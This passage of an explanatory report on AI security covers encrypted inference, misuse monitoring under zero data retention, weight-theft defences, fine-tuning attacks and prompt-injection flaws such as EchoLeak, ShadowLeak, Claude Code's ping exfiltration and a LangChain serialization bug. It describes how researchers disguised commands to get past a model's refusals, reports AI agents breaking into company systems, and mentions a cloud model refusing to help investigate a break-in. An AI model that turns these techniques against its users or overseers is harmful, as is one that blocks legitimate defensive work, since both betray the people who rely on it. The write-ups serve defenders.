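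*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. It argues that these services suit both customers and developers because the same protected area can guard customers' prompts and developers' model weights.

### Physical attacks and traffic patterns

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever runs the server, but people with physical access to the server have found ways around it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and watched the encrypted data going in and out. The processors produced identical encrypted output whenever the same data was written to the same address, and the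 resulting patterns helped the team recover secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems.

These included keys for signing attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. A key server might then send it the key that decrypts the weights, and users might send it their prompts. Another attack from the same autumn, Battering RAM, used a device that cost about $50 and worked on older memory.

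Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise these products will resist physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about hackers on the internet, who cannot attach anything to the server. It is less comforting for a company worried about the cloud provider's own staff or a government that could enter the building. Anthropic acknowledges that its design relies on compute providers to secure their data centres. Guards and locked cages therefore remain part of the protection, even though confidential computing was meant to remove the need to trust the operator.

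Encrypted connections also leak information through the size and timing of the data. Chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time, and a longer piece of text makes a larger packet. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which they trained a classifier on these patterns to pick out conversations about money laundering. For many of the 28 models they tested, the classifier could find 5–20% of the target conversations without flagging any unrelated ones, even when the unrelated ones outnumbered them 10,000 to one.

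Such an attack reveals the topic but not the words, and the eavesdropper must be able to monitor the user's connection. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to each packet, which obscures the pattern but requires sending more data.

A thief may also copy encrypted weights today and wait for a way to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a later theft of the key, a quantum computer or a mathematical breakthrough could make the copy readable. Weights that are dangerous now may be unremarkable in ten years, but old conversations may stay sensitive for longer.

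### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a protected area by letting the server compute on encrypted data. The server would return an encrypted answer without learning the prompt or the answer.

The simplest version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, already allows this for multiplication. It encrypts a number a as aᵉ mod n, where e and n are public. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

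aᵉ · bᵉ = (ab)ᵉ mod n,

which is the encryption of the product. With the toy values e = 3 and n = 33, the number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A server that has only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves 17 after division by 33. The user decrypts 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4. (Real RSA uses enormous numbers and adds random padding, which deliberately breaks this property.)

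A language model needs addition as well as multiplication. Fully homomorphic schemes support both, but they add a little random noise to each number they encrypt, and the noise grows with every multiplication. The server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it corrupts the data. Models also use functions that are not made of additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so engineers have to replace these with approximations.

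Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for a commercial chatbot. THOR, a system published in 2024, took 10.43 minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base on a pair of sentences. Without encryption, the same processor would need a small fraction of a second. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more and must repeat most of the work for every token they generate. Newer systems are faster, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI services require.

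Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. But they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the research institute MIRI. That slowdown is a large part of why protected hardware is appealing, despite its weaknesses.

Homomorphic encryption would not prevent jailbreaks even if it took little compute. The model would do the same calculation as on an unencrypted prompt, so it would refuse the same requests and the same jailbreaks would work. A classifier could run on the encrypted prompt, but its result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. The server could still block harmful requests by multiplying the encrypted answer by the classifier's encrypted result, which would be 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful.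 The user would then decrypt only zeros when a request was blocked. But the provider would never know that it had blocked anything, so it could not close the account of someone who kept trying.

### Zero data retention

Providers have the same problem today with customers whose conversations they have agreed not to keep. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which excludes their content from these logs. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they have duties of confidentiality.

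Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. Its servers may also hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. Some features, such as fine-tuning, do not support zero retention.

Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but some jailbreaks are detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through. That version may succeed because it looks harmless to the classifier. Hundreds of near-copies from one account are much more suspicious, but a system that doesn't retain requests can't count them. The mosaic attacks described earlier, which split a harmful task into innocent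 pieces, are also harder to detect without retained requests.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable and Mythos to catch such patterns, and by default it does not allow zero retention. OpenAI instead previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software examines related conversations together but OpenAI's staff never read them. A customer with zero retention keeps the conversations in storage it controls. When the software finds a pattern of misuse, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the activity's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

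OpenAI has since made this a requirement in at least one place. Its guide to Daybreak tells GPT-6 Cyber users to check that Private Safety Processing is set up if their project has zero retention and requests are failing. The scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, which never had zero retention (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*), so a jailbreaker with an ordinary subscription gains no privacy from it.

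OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep their conversations in encrypted logs on its own systems, but human reviewers can't read these logs unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also let staff read conversations that its classifiers have flagged.

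The system's main weakness is probably that OpenAI has so little information to act on. It cannot tell from a category and a severity score whether a company is testing its own network or an intruder is attacking someone else's. Attackers often claimed to have permission in the logs that Cisco Talos studied, and checking such a claim usually means reading the conversation. OpenAI's staff also cannot study a new jailbreak and train a classifier to block it unless the customer agrees to share the text, which an honest bank might well do but an attacker would not.

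Customer-controlled storage also lets a malicious customer delete or alter the records before the software examines them. Tags like those used to authenticate messages would reveal alterations. To detect deletions, OpenAI would also need an independent count of the requests, which it could keep without storing their content.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's 30-day rule was unwelcome in regulated industries, and the company worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme much like OpenAI's. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their cloud accounts under their own keys, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it for signs of misuse or stolen credentials. Anthropic planned to phase in the scheme from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero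 retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that live classifiers still check this traffic and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it.

The two schemes differ in who gets the warning. Anthropic sends flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a bank when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the bank wants to stop the thief and can tell which activity is normal. It would work badly if the customer were a reseller like Kriminal, which would learn from each flag how to avoid the next one. OpenAI receives a signal itself, which gives it at least some basis for closing such an account. Anthropic presumably relies on its choice of eligible customers to keep resellers out, much as it does with trusted access to Mythos.

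Confidential computing could make either scheme easier to trust. Customers mostly have to trust what the provider says about how its monitoring software handles their conversations. If the software ran in a protected area, an attestation could show which version was running, and an auditor could confirm that this version sends out only a category and a severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because a provider may want to change its monitoring within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, before outside auditors can inspect the new version.

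The table sets out what encryption does about the main threats.

| Threat | What encryption does |
|---|---|
| Someone intercepts a conversation on the network | Hides the words, though packet sizes and timing may reveal the topic |
| A thief copies stored conversations or weights | Makes the copy useless without the key |
| The cloud operator tries to read a running model's memory | Confidential computing blocks this, except for some attacks by people with physical access |
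| A thief logs in with a stolen account | Nothing, because the system treats the thief as the customer |
| A user sends a jailbreak | Nothing, because the model receives the decrypted text |
| A web page or email contains planted instructions | Nothing, for the same reason |
| An attacker spreads jailbreak attempts over many requests | Can hide the pattern from the provider, unless automated monitoring can still read the requests |

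## What protection is left once someone holds or retrains the weights?

Encryption protects weights only as long as the key stays secret. If a thief gets the encrypted weights and the key, or a developer publishes the weights, account checks, classifiers and logs no longer help, because they run on the provider's computers. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases weights permanently loses these options.

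A thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND counts one or arguably two cases, involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

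Refusal training stays with the weights, but a little further training can reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Sometimes an attacker does not need to retrain the model at all. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

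### Practising on one model to attack another

Access to one model's weights can also help someone jailbreak models that remain closed. With the weights, they can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, and have a program search for the best change, whereas a user of a closed model sees only its answers and has to guess which wording might work better.

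Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran such a search on small open-weight models and then tried the resulting strings on commercial ones. The strings worked on about 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the gap suggests that transfer depends heavily on the target. Transfer seems to work best between models with similar training. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why ChatGPT was also vulnerable.

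Closing accounts is also less useful against an attacker who has a copy of the model, because they can make millions of attempts on it that nobody sees and need an account only to use what worked. However, the copy would not normally include the provider's classifiers, so a prompt that works on the copy may still fail against the full product.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to keep weights from being stolen. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

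| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
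| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

An organisation cannot make up for weak security in one area by spending more in another. If engineers guard the main copy of the weights but leave a less protected copy on a research server, a thief can steal that one. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

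The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because a commercial model has to be connected to the internet to serve customers.

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres meant to meet RAND's definition of SL5, the top level, while keeping researchers productive.

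### Approvals, outgoing data and insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls alongside Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control it has described is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. A thief who steals one employee's login must therefore also deceive or compromise another employee.

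Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. At a quarter of the original size, the 18-day copy would take less than five days, which still gives the security team some time to notice.

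A thousand-word answer is only about six kilobytes, so a strict limit on outgoing data need not affect an ordinary user. But a provider that sends out hundreds of millions of answers a day may send as much data as the whole model contains. A cap on its total traffic would be too loose to stop a thief, so it has to limit individual servers or connections. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Anthropic called the first version of its limits preliminary, but reported that building it had forced the company to find out how data flows out of its systems.

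Insiders are harder to stop because they start with some of the access a thief would want. RAND's SL2 does not cover them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats and reduces the number of people who can access the weights. Some experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

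Most researchers need to run a model or train it further, but few need to copy its weights. Better software can reduce the conflict between security and research by giving them a restricted interface that prevents copying. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and background checks on investors. Such measures reduce trust and collaboration, and the experts disagreed most about them.

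### Attackers in autumn 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that their AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* ("AI startup founded by former DOGE members says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours"; 凤凰网, 2026) includes Anthropic's account that Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to other companies' products.

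The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models, but not the weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which Cathedral disputes. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report and thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

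The incident is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well separated from its office software. It does not show how well the weights are protected against an attacker who kept going. Salary records and private messages could help such an attacker choose which employees to bribe or deceive. Two-party authorisation helps mainly because the attacker would need more than one employee.

A test published on 1 December suggests that attackers will soon have much better tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).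 The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no defenders were watching the network. A setup error had also given the models more initial access than intended. A leading laboratory with a security team on duty should be a harder target. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

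This matters because RAND defines each of its security levels by the attacker it is meant to stop. If a criminal group can now use AI to do what only a state agency could do in 2024, the measures RAND lists for SL3 may no longer be enough to reach it. Measures that depend on attackers not finding a software flaw will probably lose value fastest. A speed limit built into the network hardware should last longer, since a flaw in the server's software would not make the connection faster.

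### Recovering part of a model through its interface

An attacker can also learn something about the weights without breaking in. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes recovering the last layer of two OpenAI models through ordinary requests to the company's public interface.

At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, h. The last layer, a matrix W, turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

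z = Wh.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d is perhaps a few thousand, so the scores contain far less independent information than 100,000 unrelated numbers would. If d were 2, the scores for a third prompt would normally be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. An outsider can work out d by collecting scores for more and more prompts and checking when new scores are weighted sums of earlier ones.

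Putting the scores for many prompts side by side gives a matrix Z = WH, in which each column of H is the hidden list for one prompt. Standard methods can split Z into two factors, but the factors are not unique, because (WA)(A⁻¹H) = WH for any invertible matrix A. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix.

OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let developers add a bias to any token's score, for instance to discourage a word. By combining the two features, the team could bring each token into the reported group and work out its original score. The team recovered the last layers of Ada and Babbage for less than $20, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. It also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000.

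OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped a developer's bias from affecting the probabilities it reports, which removed the cheapest method. The team also described slower attacks that don't need the probabilities, so such changes mainly make the attack more expensive. Providers can add to the expense by adding noise to the scores or limiting queries, and RAND's SL3 includes a limit on requests from the same credentials.

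A model may have a hundred layers, and a thief who steals one cannot run it on its own or use it to remove refusals. The stolen layer therefore has little immediate value to a jailbreaker. Someone who wants a working substitute would do better to train another model on the target's answers, as in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its owner decides which requests it refuses.

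### Fine-tuning as a service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. A law firm might use this to teach a model the firm's house style.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals because it adjusts the same weights that refusal training adjusted. If every example shows the model doing what the user asked, training makes compliance more likely in general. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though less severely. An honest customer might therefore make a model easier to jailbreak without realising it.

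OpenAI has screened the training examples that customers upload, using its moderation tools and a language model, and has tested the retrained models for harmful behaviour before letting customers use them. A provider can also mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues found that this reduced the damage but did not undo it completely.

Screening training examples has the same weakness as screening a conversation, since harmful content can be made to look harmless. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, showed that a customer could teach GPT-4 a code and then supply harmful training material in it. No single example looked suspicious. The finished model behaved normally when tested in plain English, but acted on harmful instructions written in the code 99% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted something close to this, arguing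 that a filter cannot classify text it cannot decode.

A customer of a fine-tuning service still has much less freedom than someone who has stolen the weights. The retrained model runs on the provider's servers, where classifiers can check each answer and staff can close the account. A classifier might not be able to decode encrypted answers, but the provider could treat a stream of unreadable text as suspicious. It could also reserve fine-tuning of its most capable models for customers it has vetted.

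### Keeping knowledge out of open-weight models

A developer who publishes weights cannot rely on any of these controls. Open-weight models still have advantages. AISI notes that people can run them without sending data to a provider, adapt them, and count on them not to change or disappear. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. The developer's main remaining option is to make sure the model never learns the most dangerous material.

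In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to create models that lacked knowledge that could help with biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related topics from the WMDP test.

Their filter works in two stages. A language model first drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove, so that a page advising people to cover their mouths when they cough would be kept even though it mentions pathogens. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version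 of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8.4% of the main training set.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to complete answers about the restricted topics without a list of choices, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier safeguards.

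The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a forbidden topic comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions before any tampering. But it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, as many honest users might do. The filtered models gained no restricted knowledge from the same training.

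Ten thousand steps is less work than it sounds. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest attack required about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. One modern accelerator can do that in well under a day, which fits the estimate of tens of dollars. An attacker's greater obstacle is probably collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text and knowing whether the result is correct.

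Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous facts placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

Nobody has shown that the same results hold for a model hundreds of times larger, which might reconstruct more of what the filter removed. Like GRAM, filtering is poorly suited to hacking skills, which are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

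### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. One method, TAR, rehearses the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

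L_useful(θ) + λ · E_a[L_safe(a(θ))].

L_useful is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks. The expression a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack a, and L_safe is low if the model is still safe after that attack. E_a averages over the simulated attacks, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to usefulness. Another method, SEAM, tries to ensure that training a model on harmful examples also ruins its general abilities.

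Both methods protect best against the attacks they were designed for. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that small variations on the usual fine-tuning attacks still get past them. It also notes that TAR and SEAM are built on the assumption that an attacker has to add the harmful ability by fine-tuning, but someone who edits the weights directly or writes the start of the model's answer doesn't need to train anything. In one test on a small Llama model, TAR combined with another safeguard, ART, held up better than the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because others had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

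The methods are hard to rank because research teams have tested their own defences against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of evaluation and applies a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. The tests include both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks.

### How far behind are open models?

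The danger from an unprotected model depends on what it can do, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar measurement from October, which put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found that the gap across all abilities averaged four months between January and May.

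AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the closed models that are still ahead. If the gap stays at six or seven months, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. But today's open models can already help attackers. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

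Defenders benefit from the same freedom. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when its usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

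A developer can't patch or withdraw an open-weight model after release, so it has to find out beforehand what the model can do without its safeguards. Few developers seem to do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Outside pressure is also weak in the United States, where the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August 2026.

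## Which coding errors undo a model's safeguards?

A developer who keeps the weights private can surround a model with classifiers, permission checks and logs. Ordinary code runs and connects these, and one mistake in it can undo a safeguard that did well in tests. An attacker who finds the mistake may not need a jailbreak.

Secure coding means writing software so that hostile input cannot make it do something its developers did not intend. Programmers have long distrusted outside input, such as text typed into a web form. When a program includes a language model, they also have to distrust the model's output, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output.

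In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. They found that 48% of the model's outputs decide what the program does next or run as code, and that 73% of those never reach a person. Codewhale, for example, runs part of a reply as a Python program whenever the reply contains a certain kind of code block. It does this without asking anyone to approve the code and without a sandbox, although its documentation calls the feature sandboxed.

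A developer can enforce a rule in three ways, which Weng and colleagues rank by strength. The weakest is to write the rule in the prompt, where the model may ignore it. The second is to have a program check the reply and reject it if it breaks the rule, which works unless the check has a bug. The strongest is to leave out the ability, for instance by never giving the model a tool that deletes files. Of the rules that the 40 agents applied at the prompt stage, 67% relied only on instructions to the model.

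The team also looked for missing checks. One AI agent inferred what each call should guarantee from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code. Another listed what the code actually guaranteed, and human reviewers reviewed the work. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, only 5.3% had every check they needed.

That figure probably overstates the danger, because many of the missing checks seem to matter more for reliability than for security. The team connected 114 of the missing checks to a possible attack. These came from 60 underlying faults. The researchers could trigger 38 of those faults in a running program, and a small change to the code stopped all 38.

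### Keeping permissions and secrets out of the prompt

Suppose an assistant can delete user accounts. Its developers could add a permission check to each function the model may call, but if they forget one, anybody who can steer the model can use that function. Engineers call this failing open, because the action goes ahead when the check is missing or broken.

NCC Group recommends a design that fails closed, so that a request without a valid session token has no effect. The software attaches the user's token and sends the request through the same checks as a click on the website. The model does not need to handle the token, and it should not choose whose account to change if the software can look up the user's ID. For actions such as resetting a password, NCC Group suggests a confirmation button that works independently of the model.

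Putting secrets in the system prompt is another error, because an attacker may extract it. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a security researcher's account of a flaw in that product, starts with extracting the system prompt, which the researcher treats as a routine first step. Any password in that prompt would have been exposed. If the password is kept in the surrounding software instead, an attacker can't get it by persuading the model, provided that none of the model's tools can read it.

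### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several safeguards in turn.

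A classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed the ones in an email because they read like an ordinary request to its human recipient. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed a second way that the same text format allows. The attacker could therefore have Copilot put an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's address. The chat window loaded images automatically, which would send the data out.

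Another safeguard allowed images only from approved websites. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the attacker could use it to pass the data on.

Microsoft's main mistake was trusting the model's output. A filter that removes dangerous formatting has to recognize every way of writing it. It is safer to convert the whole answer to plain text, restore only a short list of harmless formatting, and load images only from addresses the application created. The list of approved sites also needed to account for what an outsider could use each site to do.

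Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from content that comes from outside. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which makes Copilot less useful but prevents attackers from reaching it through those messages.

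Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a fix in the user's chat window would not have stopped it, and the victim's employer might have found no trace on its network.

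### Lists that allow too much

The Claude Code flaw described earlier, in which planted text could make the agent send out secret keys through ping, came from a list of commands that the agent could run without approval. Embrace The Red found the list in the product's code and asked Claude which commands an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out four that contact other computers.

Because the approval step was missing, the model's trained refusals were the last safeguard. The model refused the researcher's first, direct attempts to read out the keys, and it would not contact websites known for security testing. The researcher got past both refusals by disguising the command's purpose and using an ordinary web address.

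The list broke the rule of least privilege because it approved commands by name without limiting what they could send or to whom. The researcher proposed removing the four commands from the list so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 6 June. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

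A year later, Claude Code had a similar problem with websites. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) records that data could leave through Hugging Face's domain, which was pre-approved for the agent's web-reading tool. Approving a whole website permits every use of it, including uses the developer never considered.

Another coding error affected Claude Code's network sandbox, which is meant to allow connections only to approved sites. A cautious team might approve none, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the sandbox then allowed every connection. Anthropic fixed the error on 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available. Aonan Guan, who studies such flaws, complained that the official record named only an underlying library, so teams using Claude Code could not tell that their sandbox had been off.

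*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the flaw's severity as 1.8 out of 10. That seems low for a flaw in a safeguard meant to contain a model that someone has already tricked.

### LangChain and the data it had saved itself

LangChain is a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models. It often saves data (serialisation) and loads it again later (deserialisation), for example to keep a conversation's history. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved label, which the loading function uses to identify the objects it should rebuild as working parts of the program.

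When ordinary data contained the same label, LangChain's saving function failed to mark that data as harmless. Cyata (2025) explains that a planted instruction could lead a model to write the label into the extra fields that accompany its answer. LangChain would then save those fields, load them again and build whatever object they described.

LangChain already limited the kinds of object it would build, but some permitted ones could do damage. One made a network request as soon as it was created. By default, the loading function also filled in secrets from the computer's settings. Together, these let an attacker send a secret key to a server of their choice without seeing the model's answer. The researcher at Cyata, a security company, noted that the flaw had remained in a much-studied toolkit for two and a half years, perhaps because a missing line of code is harder to spot than a wrong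 one.

LangChain trusted the saved data because its own software had saved it, even though a model had written part of it. The December 2025 fix added the missing step. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* also lists safer defaults, including a shorter list of permitted objects and no automatic access to secrets. These reduce the damage if someone finds another way in.

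Researchers soon found a way around the new step. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), published in May, describes it, along with older parts of LangChain that still accepted any object on the full list. LangChain fixed the first problem and began retiring the older parts. Applications that reduced incoming requests to plain text before passing them to LangChain were unlikely to be at risk from the second problem, even before it was discovered.

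### Tool connectors without a lock

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. A connector that uses MCP may control a database or a web server, so it needs the same protection as any other administrative tool.

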